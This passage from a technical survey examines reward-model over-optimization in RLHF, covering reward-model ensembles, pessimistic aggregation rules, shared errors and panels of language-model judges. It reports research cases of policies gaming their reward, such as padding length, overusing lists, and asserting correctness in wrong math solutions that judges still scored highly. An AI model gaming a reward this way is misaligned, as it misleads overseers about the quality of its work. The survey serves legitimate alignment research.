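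Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to responses unlike the training data. For example, a proxy may learn from ordinary responses that longer answers are better, and then reward length far beyond the point where it helps. Simple random noise would not explain the decline. They show that if the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and noise are both normally distributed, the expected gold score always rises with the proxy score, but more slowly. If the noise varies as much as the gold score, each extra point of proxy score adds half a point of gold score on average.

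### Three ways to combine the scores

Let R₁, …, Rₖ be the scores that k reward models give the same response. Coste and colleagues compared three rules:

- mean: (R₁ + … + Rₖ)/k
- minimum: min(R₁, …, Rₖ)
- variance penalty: mean − w × variance, where the variance is the average squared distance of the scores from their mean, and w sets the strength of the penalty

They call the last two rules conservative. Taking the mean is not conservative, because one model that badly overrates a response can raise the average.

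According to Coste and colleagues, taking the minimum prevents over-optimization as long as, for every response the policy might produce, at least one member does not overestimate the true reward. That member can differ from one response to the next. In the earlier notation, where member i gives a score of r* + b + eᵢ, the lowest eᵢ must be no higher than −b. If each of five members independently overrated half of all responses, all five would overrate about 3% of them, or about 390 out of 12,500. If the members made identical errors, all five would overrate the same half.

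Even when the condition holds, it only guarantees that the minimum is a lower limit on the true reward, and the true reward can fall while that limit rises. Suppose the minimum climbs from −1 to 0 and then to 1 during training. The true reward could go from 0 to 3 and back down to 1 without dropping below the minimum. The policy would end up better than it started, but the second half of training would have made it worse.

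The three rules are closely related. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive them all from one pessimistic score,

−λ × log(average of e^(−Rᵢ/λ))

where λ is the strength of the KL penalty, as before. A very large λ gives the mean, and a λ near zero gives the minimum. If the uncertainty about the reward follows a normal distribution, the expression equals the variance penalty with w = 1/(2λ).

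The variance penalty can go wrong when the scores are far from normally distributed. Suppose four models give a response 2 and the fifth gives it −3, so the mean is 1 and the variance is 4. With w = 0.5, the penalized score is −1, a reasonable compromise. With w = 5, it is −19, far below the lowest model score. The exact expression at the corresponding λ of 0.1 gives −2.84. Hahami and colleagues also point out that five members give only a rough estimate of the variance, with a typical error of about 71%.

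### Five small reward models and one large one

Coste and colleagues' gold model was a 7-billion-parameter reward model that Dubois and colleagues had trained on human preferences. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters, and the proxies had 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion. The policy wrote two responses to each of 46,000 prompts, and the gold model labeled the better one. In a second version of the data, the researchers flipped 25% of the labels, which is roughly the rate at which human raters disagree.

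All five members of an ensemble started from the same pretrained network and trained on identical data. The random seed changed only the order of the training examples and the initial weights of the final layer, which produces the score.

In best-of-n with up to 12,500 samples, ensembles of 44-million-parameter models raised the final gold score above the average single-model result by about 30% without label noise and about 75% with it. The two conservative rules showed no over-optimization, but the mean over-optimized when the labels were noisy.

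The results without label noise are weaker evidence, because Coste and colleagues found over-optimization hard to observe with clean labels, even for single reward models. Best-of-12,500 corresponds to a divergence of only 8.4, so a longer search might have revealed more over-optimization.

In PPO training with no KL penalty, the conservative rules reduced over-optimization but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty of 0.01 eliminated it with no noticeable loss of performance. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which lowered the gold score by keeping the policy too close to its starting point. In a longer run with noisy labels, the ensembles stayed stable for 10,000 training steps, more than three times the usual number.

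These gains do not all come from pessimism, since the 30% and 75% improvements in best-of-n apply to all three rules, including the mean. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the gold model scored an ensemble's final response higher than a single reward model's, with noisy labels.

| Reward-model size | Best-of-n, mean | Best-of-n, variance penalty | PPO, mean | PPO, variance penalty |
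|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 million | 57.7 | 61.3 | 50.8 | 59.0 |
| 1.3 billion | 72.3 | 73.8 | 56.2 | 63.1 |

With 44-million-parameter models, the three rules were practically tied in best-of-n, at 57.8% for the mean, 58.3% for the minimum and 58.2% for the variance penalty. Averaging alone can help a lot. In the simple noise model of Gao and colleagues, averaging five proxies with independent noise would raise the gain in gold score per proxy point from 0.5 to 0.83. Pessimism improved more on averaging under PPO, perhaps because PPO can keep moving the policy toward responses whose mean score is too high, while best-of-n can only choose among the starting policy's responses.

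### Which errors did the members share?

Some of the exploitable errors clearly differed between ensemble members. When Coste and colleagues optimized against each reward model separately, some led to over-optimization and others did not. Accuracy on held-out data did not predict which ones would. The model with the highest validation loss was among those that did not lead to over-optimization, so an ensemble was a better safeguard than picking the model that performed best on held-out data.

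Label noise is more complicated because every member trained on the same randomly flipped labels. All five therefore share some of the resulting error, and only the part that depends on the seed shows up as disagreement. Revealing the rest would require a new set of labels. The seed did affect the error, since disagreement started much higher with noisy labels than with clean ones. During PPO training on noisy labels, disagreement grew about 2.5-fold when the policy optimized the mean, but only about 20% with the variance penalty. This fits the idea that the policy was exploiting individual members' mistakes and that the penalty discouraged it.

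The five members probably shared most of the error that came from their limited size, since copies of the same 44-million-parameter network are likely to make the same mistakes. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, measured how closely disagreement between ensemble members tracks a reward model's error. They fine-tuned ensembles from one pretrained network on labels from another reward model, so they could calculate each error exactly. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.25 with three members and reached at most 0.36 with 42, so disagreement explained at most about 13% of the variation in error. Training each member on a different random half of the data made no significant difference.

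Gleave and Irving tested their ensembles on existing summaries, not on text that an optimizer had selected for its high scores. Disagreement between reward models may be more informative about extreme responses, which would help explain why the conservative rules worked as well as they did. In one such response reported by Coste and colleagues, a policy trained with PPO on a single reward model was asked for the airport closest to Seattle and wrote a long answer that repeatedly called the same airport a major hub. The conservative policies avoided this repetition, but they placed Seattle-Tacoma airport at distances from 10.7 to about 70 miles away, at most one of which can be right. An ensemble of small reward models that lack this information is unlikely to detect such a mistake, whatever its size.

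The table sorts the sources of error in the experiment by whether pessimism could reach them.

| Source of error | Does it differ between members? | How the experiment treated it |
|---|---|---|
| Random seed | yes | included |
| Too few labels, or flipped labels | partly, since all members trained on the same data | included |
| Limited model size and shared pretraining | probably very little | included |
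| Gap between the gold model and what people want | no | counted as zero |

### Fresh labels

New labels can correct an error that every ensemble member shares, because the gold model can give a low score to a response that all the proxies overrate. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) used the same gold model but retrained the proxy over four rounds, each time adding labels for the latest policy's responses. With 70-million-parameter proxies, training one model on all the labels so far worked better than combining the models from successive rounds. The mean of those models did not significantly outperform the most recent one. With 160-million-parameter proxies, by the fourth round the mean and the minimum performed nearly as well as the single model trained on all the labels. A little over-optimization remained in every version.

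These ensembles combined models from different rounds instead of different seeds, so the result does not directly test Coste and colleagues' method. It does suggest that developers who can afford more labels should first use them to train a better reward model.

Other researchers have looked for uncertainty estimates that are better or need fewer computing resources. *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2024) reports better best-of-n results than ensembles. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, estimate uncertainty from the last layer of a single reward model, so they do not need to keep several large models in memory. For their guarantee, they assume that the true reward generated the preference labels, much as Jin and colleagues assumed that the recorded rewards were the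 right ones.

### What the gold model leaves out

The gap between a proxy and the true reward has two parts:

proxy − true reward = (proxy − gold) + (gold − true reward)

Experiments with a gold model measure the error between the proxy reward model and the gold model, and treat the error between the gold model and what people want as zero. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work. Labelers may choose responses that only appear to be what they want, and a gold model trained on those choices will score the responses as if they were. Gao and colleagues also warn that results may not carry over to real settings if reward models' errors are substantially correlated.

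The gold model that Coste and colleagues used may overrate long responses. Dubois and colleagues found that their crowdworkers favored longer responses. Their starting model wrote 278 characters on average, and choosing the best of 16 responses raised this to 570. If the gold model learned to overrate length, accurate proxies will learn to do the same. Pessimism cannot remove an error that all five proxies share, and the experiment will not detect this one because the gold model shares it too.

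As in the synthetic setup, the win rate rose and then fell when Dubois and colleagues trained reward models on human labels and had people judge the resulting policies. It also fell with a varied pool of simulated raters and 25% of labels flipped at random, but not when the labels and judgments came from GPT-4 with a single prompt, which was much more consistent than people. Inconsistent labels therefore seem to cause much of the over-optimization that people notice, and ensembles can correct part of the resulting error. But crowdworkers supplied both the training labels and the final judgments in the human experiment, so it could not reveal a bias they all shared.

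Coste and colleagues' results are good evidence that conservative ensembles can limit the harm from mistakes a reward model makes in learning from its labels. These mistakes are a form of misspecification, because the reward model is the specified reward here, so the results bear more directly on misspecification than any result about critics. The evidence does not cover labels that consistently favor the wrong responses. With human preference data, Eisenstein and colleagues found several real reward hacks that ensembles did not prevent. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) notes that some failures occur in every member, even when the members differ in their pretraining.

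## Reward-model ensembles tested on human preferences

Eisenstein and colleagues trained reward models on human preferences instead of a gold model's labels. They pretrained their own networks so they could build ensembles whose members each started from a different one. These ensembles beat both single models and ensembles whose members shared a pretrained network, but policies still learned to exploit mistakes that all the members made.

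### Twenty-five reward models for each task and size

The researchers pretrained T5 language models from scratch with 220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters. They did five runs at each size, which differed only in the random seed that set the initial weights and the sample of web text. They then fine-tuned each network five times per task with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models for every task and size. This resembles the earlier thought experiment of retraining a reward model over and over, except that all 25 models learned from the same labels.

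There were three tasks:

- TL;DR: summarize a Reddit post. The labels are people's choices between two summaries.
- Helpfulness: write a digital assistant's next reply. The labels are people's choices between two replies.
- XSum/NLI: summarize a news article accurately. The reward model learns from examples labeled for whether one text follows from another, so this task does not use preferences.

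Scores from different preference models may not be directly comparable. Under the Bradley-Terry model, only score differences matter, so a reward model can add any constant to all its scores for a prompt without changing its predictions. If such a constant put one member's scores three points below the others', the minimum would nearly always be that member's score. Eisenstein and colleagues prevented this with a small training penalty that keeps the two scores in each pair centered on zero. *RewardUQ* describes this step as crucial and often overlooked.

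Two models, rather than people, evaluated the final outputs. The first was T5-XXL, a larger reward model trained on the same labels as the others. The win rate under T5-XXL is the share of prompts on which it scores the optimized policy's response above the starting policy's. T5-XXL might share the smaller models' errors, so PaLM 2, a general language model not trained on the reward data, also compared the two responses. Each pair was presented in both orders, with eight answers sampled per order, and the majority answer was used.

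### Models that agreed until a policy was optimized

On held-out TL;DR comparisons, the 25 reward models of the largest size picked the summary people preferred 71.4% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points, so they differed little in accuracy on this test.

The reward models' scores were much less alike on outputs that one of the models had chosen. Eisenstein and colleagues had each model pick the best of 64 summaries, then scored the winner with the other models. The table shows how much higher the winner scored than a single random summary.

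| Who scores the winner | Smallest models | Largest models |
|---|---|---|
| The model that picked it | 1.39 | 2.21 |
| Models with the same pretraining | 1.32 | 1.96 |
| Models with different pretraining | 1.11 | 1.68 |

For the largest models, about 11% of the apparent gain disappeared when the scorer had a different fine-tuning seed, and another 13% disappeared when it also had a different pretraining seed. The total drop was at least as large as for the smallest models. Separately pretrained models agree on the remaining 76%, which includes both real improvement and errors they all share. Comparing the models with one another cannot separate the two.

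Two of the largest reward models gave their highest score to the same summary out of 64 in 43% of cases if they shared pretraining and in 26% if they did not. As reinforcement learning trained a policy against one reward model, the models' rankings of the policy's outputs also became less correlated, especially when the KL penalty was weak and the models had different pretraining.

### What the ensembles gained

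Each ensemble had five members that differed in either their fine-tuning seed or their pretraining seed. The table gives the largest models' win rates in percent, as judged by T5-XXL. The policy chose the best of 64 responses on TL;DR and the best of 32 on helpfulness.

| Task | Single model | Different fine-tuning, mean | Different fine-tuning, minimum | Different pretraining, mean | Different pretraining, minimum |
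|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR | 85.3 | 87.3 | 86.8 | 90.0 | 88.3 |
| Helpfulness | 77.9 | 80.5 | 78.8 | 81.6 | 79.2 |

Pretraining the models separately helped on both tasks. On TL;DR, averaging the rewards from five separately pretrained 770-million-parameter models gave 85.0%, about the same as one model with four times as many parameters.

Pessimism contributed little in the experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues. Taking the minimum reward across the ensemble did worse overall than the other aggregation rules, while the mean was usually at or near the top. On helpfulness, the minimum of five separately pretrained models did worse than the mean of five that shared pretraining. The main exception was TL;DR with the smallest models, where the minimum of separately pretrained models scored 72.7% and their mean scored 72.1%. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that high variance, the problem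 a minimum should help with most, may be a bigger problem there.

Reinforcement learning moved the policies much farther than best-of-n did, and over-optimization appeared. The next table shows T5-XXL's average scores for policies trained on TL;DR with the smallest reward models. A smaller λ means a weaker KL penalty.

| Reward used in training | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.03 | λ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | −0.40 | −0.46 | −1.78 |
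| Different fine-tuning, mean | −0.39 | −0.46 | −1.31 |
| Different pretraining, mean | −0.37 | −0.34 | −0.82 |
| Different pretraining, mean minus standard deviation | −0.33 | −0.25 | −0.96 |

Every version got worse at the weakest penalty, though separate pretraining roughly halved the decline. Subtracting the standard deviation helped under moderate optimization but hurt under the strongest. With the two larger sizes, the scores T5-XXL gave to policies trained on separately pretrained ensembles did not fall at any penalty tested.

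PaLM 2 judged only the policies trained with the largest reward models, and it also rated the ensembles above single models. But the policies' win rates under PaLM 2 declined as they moved farther from their starting point, a sign of over-optimization that did not appear in the T5-XXL evaluations. Eisenstein and colleagues conclude that an evaluator trained on the same preference data can overestimate performance.

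### Mistakes common to every member

Eisenstein and colleagues then examined the policies' outputs and identified five ways the text changed dramatically during reinforcement learning with the 770-million-parameter models.

| Task | Change in the policy's outputs | Pattern in the preference data |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | about half of replies contain lists | about 8% of both preferred and rejected replies do |
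| TL;DR | summaries double in length | preferred summaries are slightly longer |
| TL;DR | the text copied from the post doubles in length | preferred summaries copy slightly more |
| XSum/NLI | summaries become much shorter | no preference data |
| XSum/NLI | summaries contain fewer numbers | no preference data |

The changes appeared whether a policy trained on a single reward model or on the mean of five separately pretrained ones. In the two TL;DR cases, the models had greatly amplified a slight tendency in the labels. In the factuality task, a short summary without figures makes fewer claims that the article could contradict, so all the reward models probably gave such summaries higher scores. This would explain why ensembles helped little on that task and why different pretraining made almost no difference.

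These policies used the mean, so they don't directly test pessimism. Using the minimum would probably have done little to shorten the summaries, since policies trained on the individual members also wrote longer ones. It might have reduced the share of list replies somewhat, because only three of the five members raised that share to about 50%.

Lists and long answers are mistakes only if people don't want them. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* with four reward models trained on the same preference data, two built on Google's Gemma models and two on Meta's Llama models. They wrote pairs of responses that differed mainly in one feature, such as length or jargon, and compared the models' choices with the majority view of three human raters. On average, the models' choices differed from the majority view more than half the time for vague or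 jargon-filled answers, but only about 15% of the time for lists. People often do like lists, so a reward model that favors them is partly right, even if a policy that uses them in half its replies has gone too far.

Bharadwaj and colleagues traced some of these biases to the labels. When only one response in a training pair used a list, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time; for jargon, the figure was 54.4%. Every model trained on these labels can learn to favor jargon, whichever company pretrained it. Further training on pairs that marked the exaggerated response as worse reduced the average disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5%. This training adds information about what people want, which no rule for combining existing scores can do.

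### Agreement far from the training data

An invented example shows how five reward models can agree and all be wrong. Suppose they are trained on summaries of 100 to 200 characters, and raters tend to prefer the longer ones. The models learn to add 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 points for every extra 100 characters. The true reward rises with length up to 200 characters and then falls, so all five wrongly predict that it keeps rising beyond that length.

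Every model scores a 400-character summary 1.6 to 2.4 points higher than a 200-character one. The ensemble's minimum score rises by 1.6, then by another 0.8 for each further 100 characters. A variance penalty eventually stops the rise, because variance grows with the square of the distance from the training data. But with the weight of 0.5 that Coste and colleagues found best for best-of-n, the penalized score doesn't peak until 5,000 characters past the training data. The models differ in how much they reward length, but nothing in the data would lead any of them to predict that more length eventually makes a summary worse.

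Eisenstein and colleagues explain their results similarly. Earlier research had found that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad examples but underestimate it far from the training data, where optimization pushes a policy's outputs. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) also warns that all ensemble members may make consistent errors on these outputs without additional information about them.

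Optimization also selects for responses that the ensemble members agree in rating highly. A response that only one member overrates gains little ensemble reward, so the errors that survive optimization are disproportionately shared ones. Agreement is therefore weaker evidence of quality for a heavily optimized policy's most likely outputs than for ordinary text. The theorem of Monteiro Paes and colleagues implies that averaging over more members of the same kind would not remove these shared errors.

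### The suspicion about shared pretraining

Gleave and Irving found that their ensembles' disagreement explained at most about 13% of the variation in error, and they suspected that shared pretraining was the cause. They also tried using disagreement to select 4,096 of about 93,000 human comparisons for training a 417-million-parameter reward model. Selecting the comparisons with the most disagreement worked no better than selecting at random, although those comparisons should be the most instructive if disagreement reflects gaps in what an ensemble has learned.

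The ensemble's average predictions were well calibrated, meaning that the predicted probabilities matched how often the predictions were right, but its estimates of uncertainty due to limited knowledge were poor. Gleave and Irving proposed that fine-tuning needs few labels because each member stays close to the pretrained network, but that this closeness also makes the members alike. They recommended pretraining several smaller networks instead of one large one.

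Eisenstein and colleagues' results support this diagnosis, since separately pretrained models disagreed more and made better ensembles. But the benefit was limited. In best-of-n sampling with the largest models and rewards averaged across the ensemble, separate pretraining added 2.7 points to the win rate on TL;DR and 1.1 on helpfulness. The five pretraining runs also shared an architecture, a training objective and a source of text, so they were far from independent.

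### Why the two studies reached different conclusions

| | Coste and colleagues | Eisenstein and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Source of labels | a large gold model, with random flips in some runs | people |
| Difference between members | fine-tuning seed | fine-tuning seed or pretraining seed |
| Evaluator | the same gold model | a larger model trained on the same labels, and PaLM 2 |
| Pessimism compared with the mean | better in reinforcement learning | usually no better |
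| Over-optimization | eliminated with a small KL penalty | reduced |

Diversity cannot explain the difference in results, because the study with the more diverse ensembles had the more negative results. The strength of optimization may explain part of it. Eisenstein and colleagues trained each policy roughly to convergence, for 20,000 steps, while Coste and colleagues usually stopped at 3,000 in their synthetic study. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that a policy measured partway through training may not yet have found the highest reward available at that distance from its starting point. But Coste and colleagues also ran their ensembles for 10,000 steps with noisy labels and saw no collapse.

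The best explanation is probably that the gold model supplied both the labels and the judgments, so its biases counted as correct. Random label flips do not change this, because they have no consistent direction and so cannot train every ensemble member to favor long answers the way human labels can.

The most direct evidence for this explanation comes from Eisenstein and colleagues, who changed the evaluator while keeping the policies and reward models the same. PaLM 2, which had not been trained on the labels, detected more over-optimization than the evaluator that had. But PaLM 2 is an imperfect substitute for people. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that more recent language models used as judges preferred flattering responses in about 75% to 85% of cases, compared with about 50% for people. A better test would have people who did not supply the training labels judge the final policies,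 which neither study did.

### More diverse reward models since 2025

Changing the pretrained model creates larger differences than changing its seed. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) trained reward models from Llama and Gemma on identical preference data with identical settings, then had them score every possible one-word answer to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is. The Llama models gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success", and the Gemma models to words about relationships, such as "love".

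About 100,000 comparisons were enough to close most of this gap, but models built on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from both the Llama and Gemma models after that much training. An ensemble of Llama and Gemma models could therefore detect some biases that five copies of either would share, but its disagreement would not show which model was closer to what people want. One-word answers are also a narrow test. Training on more labels makes the models alike only by pulling them toward the labels, including any bias the labels contain. The four models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested came from the Llama and Gemma families, and on average they still favored jargon and vagueness more than people did.

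Many developers use less diverse ensembles to save memory. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) describes an ensemble of ten reward models that share one frozen Gemma network and differ only in their final layers. It takes up about 9 gigabytes, while ten separate models would take up about 90. RewardUQ compares several methods of estimating a reward model's uncertainty, including ensembles of this kind, and finds that none is consistently best and that the network's size and starting point matter more than the choice of method. Methods that kept the network frozen did much better when it had already been trained on a large set of preferences. This training makes the ensemble members more accurate but also gives them all the same starting point. The comparison did not include reinforcement learning, so it doesn't show how well these estimates hold up under optimization.

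*UMM-RM* (Fu and Xue, 2026) creates diversity within a single reward model. It copies parts of one network into eight "experts", trains them to specialize in different kinds of prompts, and merges them back into one model by averaging their weights. In reinforcement learning with a 1.1-billion-parameter model, most versions of UMM-RM generally earned higher gold scores than four ordinary reward models combined using the mean, minimum or a variance penalty, but the gold score still fell after its peak. The gold model was trained on the same preference data as the reward models, so the experiment has the weakness that PaLM 2 exposed in T5-XXL.

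Correcting known mistakes has not solved the problem either. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes a reward model retrained on exploits an earlier policy had found. Its average accuracy on test data was about the same as the original's. When a new policy trained against it, the reward kept rising while scores on a separate benchmark, MindEval, rose and then fell, as they had before. Most of the new policy's exploits differed from the old ones.

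## Panels of language-model judges under optimization

Developers can use an existing language model as a judge, asking it whether a response is good and using its answer as the reward, instead of training a reward model on preference labels. Some combine several judges into a panel, hoping that if one judge overrates a response, the others will not. Judges from different companies should make more varied mistakes than reward models trained on the same labels, so developers can use panels to test how much diversity helps.

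### Training against four judges

*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (Rentschler and Roberts, 2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. The judge received the problem, the model's solution and its final answer, followed by the question "Is the answer correct?" The reward was the logarithm of the probability that the judge would answer "Yes". At first the model judged its own solutions. Its accuracy rose from about 30% to more than 90%, close to that of a model rewarded for matching the correct answers.

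The researchers then kept training long after accuracy had leveled off. The reward continued to rise, but accuracy fell sharply. The solutions became formulaic. Some repeated the final answer over and over, and others asserted that "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer".

To make the reward harder to exploit, Rentschler and Roberts used four judges: the model itself, which kept changing as it trained, and fixed copies of Llama-3.2-3B, SmolLM3-3B and Mistral-Nemo. The reward was the average of the judges' log-probabilities. It rose more smoothly than the single judge's reward, but accuracy again collapsed late in training while the reward kept rising. The model had learned to write wrong solutions that most of the judges scored highly.

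Averaging logarithms is already somewhat pessimistic. If three judges give "Yes" a probability of 0.9 and the fourth gives it 0.01, the ordinary average is 0.68, but averaging the logarithms gives the equivalent of 0.29. A very low probability from one judge therefore lowers the reward a lot, and the panel's reward is unlikely to have kept rising unless such low probabilities had become rare.

### What averaging removes and what disagreement measures

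In *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, Afrin and Shihab work out which errors a panel can correct. If a response has true quality q, judge j scores it q + c + uⱼ, where c is the error all the judges share and uⱼ is judge j's own error (b and eᵢ in the earlier discussion of reward models). The shared error can vary from response to response, for example if all the judges favor confident wording.

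Suppose that c and all the uⱼ are uncorrelated and average zero across responses, and that the uⱼ have equal variance. The mean score of J judges then has the error c + (u₁ + … + u_J)/J. The variances of uncorrelated errors add up, so

variance of the mean's error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J

As noted earlier, a shared error cancels out of the differences between scores. With disagreement defined as the variance of the judges' scores for a response, this leaves

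expected disagreement = Var(u) × (J − 1)/J

An invented example compares two panels of four judges. A single judge has an error variance of 1 in both.

| | Panel 1 | Panel 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Var(c) | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Var(u) | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Variance of the mean's error | 0.925 | 0.325 |
| Expected disagreement | 0.075 | 0.675 |

The judges in panel 1 agree much more closely, but their mean score is much less accurate, so a developer who took agreement as a sign of reliability would wrongly choose panel 1.

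### The effective number of judges

The same formula shows how many independent judges a panel is worth. If one judge's error has variance σ² and two judges' errors have correlation ρ, then Var(c) = ρσ² and Var(u) = (1 − ρ)σ², as with the twin critics. Substituting these gives

variance of the mean's error = σ² × (1 + (J − 1)ρ)/J

With n independent judges, the variance would be σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of judges:

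J_eff = J/(1 + (J − 1)ρ)

Four judges with a correlation of ρ = 0.6 are equivalent to 4/2.8, or 1.43, independent judges. A hundred are equivalent to 1.66, and adding more cannot raise the equivalent number above 1/ρ, or 1.67.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied this formula to nine language models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In three of the four tests, the models judge how sentences relate to each other, such as whether one follows from another, and the majority view of 100 human annotators counts as correct. In the fourth, RewardBench, they judge which of two responses is better. The panel decides by majority vote.

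| Test | Effective judges out of nine | Panel's accuracy | Best single judge's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% |

On MNLI, the average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to about 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent ones. Kohli estimated that independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94% accuracy. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. More elaborate ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between actual and predicted accuracy. Using the best single judge would often have worked better than voting, but a developer needs correct answers to identify it.

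Some of the correlation may come from ambiguous items, where the majority view is a poor standard of correctness. But on items where at least 80% of annotators agreed, the panel was still equivalent to only 2.67 independent judges. Choosing judges from different developers helped little. The most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60, while the two OpenAI models had a correlation of 0.44.

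Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found the same pattern among more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices among the wrong answers. Models from the same developer had more correlated errors. More accurate models did too, even after the researchers accounted for developer and other shared features. Using better judges may therefore reduce the number of mistakes without making the remaining mistakes more independent.

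Repeating one model is even worse. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports error correlations between 0.94 and 0.97 for panels of repeated Qwen3 judges. At a correlation of 0.95, nine judges provide only as much information as 1.05 independent judges.

### Why scores cannot reveal a shared error

Afrin and Shihab prove that a developer cannot estimate c from the scores without further information or assumptions. The proof has three steps.

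1. Write each judge's score as true quality plus error, q + eⱼ.
2. Choose any function h that assigns a number to each response and averages zero across responses. Add h to the true quality and subtract it from every judge's error.
3. The new quality and errors add up to (q + h) + (eⱼ − h) = q + eⱼ, so every score is the same as before.

The shared error has changed from c to c − h, but the scores are the same, and so is any average, correlation or measure of disagreement computed from them. The scores therefore fit both accounts equally well. If h equals c, the new account has no shared error, and true quality is the component that the judges' scores have in common.

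For example, suppose three judges score two responses, A and B. In the second account, h is −3 for A and +3 for B.

| Response | Scores | Quality, first account | Errors, first account | Quality, second account | Errors, second account |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7, 8, 9 | 8 | −1, 0, +1 | 5 | +2, +3, +4 |
| B | 7, 6, 5 | 6 | +1, 0, −1 | 9 | −2, −3, −4 |

A is better in the first account and B in the second. The mean and the minimum scores both favor A, so they are right only in the first account. A more pessimistic rule might favor B, but it would then be wrong in the first account. Any rule that uses only the scores must make the same choice in both accounts, so it will be wrong in one of them.

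### How much a search can exploit

The variance formula describes a typical response, but best-of-n looks for the response with the highest score, which tends to be one the judges overrate. Afrin and Shihab bound the resulting error for a search over K candidates. They assume that large errors in the panel's mean score are no more likely than under a normal distribution with variance v. (The precise condition, called sub-Gaussian, is that the average of e^(tz) is at most e^(t²v/2) for every number t, where z is the error.)

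Let z₁, …, z_K be the errors for the K candidates. For any positive t, e^(t × max z) is at most the sum of the K terms e^(tzₖ), whose expected total is at most K × e^(t²v/2). Jensen's inequality then gives

E[max z] ≤ (log K)/t + tv/2

The right side is smallest when t = √(2 log K/v), which gives

E[max z] ≤ √(2v log K)

On average, the panel overrates the selected response by at most this amount, excluding any constant error shared by all responses to the prompt. The selected response's true quality is on average at most twice this amount below the best candidate's, because the panel may overrate the response it selects and underrate the best one.

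With σ² = 1 and 32 candidates, the bound on overrating is 2.63 for one judge and 1.32 for four independent judges. If four judges have normally distributed errors with a correlation of 0.6, v is 0.7 and the bound is 2.20. Adding more judges of the same kind cannot lower this bound below 2.04. Searching 1,024 candidates instead of 32 doubles log K, which raises every bound by 41%.

These are upper limits, and the one on lost quality is loose. In simulations of 120 combinations of panel size, correlation and number of candidates, the average loss never exceeded 12% of its bound. The bounds also require the assumption about errors to hold for every candidate, including any found by using earlier scores to guide the search. Reinforcement learning can violate this assumption by moving the policy toward responses that the judges systematically overrate, as probably happened in the experiment with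 four judges.

### An audit with small reward models

Afrin and Shihab then tested panels of small reward models, which scored responses directly instead of answering questions about them. Two small language models each wrote 32 responses to every prompt, and a larger reward model outside the panel served as the proxy for true quality. The table compares one judge with a panel of four on the audit's score scale.

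| Model writing the responses | Effective judges out of four | Overrating of the selected response, one judge → four | Quality lost compared with the best response, one judge → four |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-360M | 1.56 | 1.19 → 0.80 | 1.80 → 1.62 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1.49 | 1.27 → 0.69 | 1.72 → 1.45 |

Overrating fell by 33% and 46%, but the loss of quality fell by only 10% and 16%, so a panel can score responses more accurately without choosing much better ones. The audit tested only one four-judge panel, so some of the improvement may come from which judges were added rather than how many.

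The estimate of about 1.5 effective judges also depends on the larger reward model, which stands in for true quality. Its random errors enter every judge's measured error, so they look like an error the judges share. For example, four judges with error variances of 1 and correlations of 0.5 are worth 1.6 independent judges, but they will appear to be worth only 1.33 if the reward model has an independent error with variance 0.5. If the reward model instead makes the same mistakes as the judges, it will hide part of their shared error and make the panel look better than it is.

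A second audit avoided this problem by using GSM8K, where true quality is whether the final answer is correct. Five reward models scored 32 answers to each of 120 problems. For 44 of the problems, at least one of the 32 answers was correct.

| Rule | Problems with a correct answer selected |
|---|---|
| Best single judge, chosen on other data | 9 |
| CARE, a method that models shared errors | 11 |
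| Mean | 12 |
| Minimum | 13 |
| Mean with a penalty for disagreement | 13 |
| Weights chosen to reduce the mean's error variance | 13 |

The minimum beat the mean by one problem, and none of the rules differed reliably from the mean. Using five judges instead of one raised the share of correct selections by 2.8 percentage points (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8) and clearly reduced overrating. These results come from one task and a generator that was correct on only 3% of attempts, so they cannot rule out a useful advantage for the minimum elsewhere.

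### What a growing panel converges to

The convergence theorem of Monteiro Paes and colleagues, described earlier, also applies to a growing panel whose mean score is the reward. Its proof first shows that similar rewards lead to policies with similar true reward. For two rewards r and s,

difference in true reward ≤ C × (standard deviation of r*) × (root-mean-square difference between r and s)

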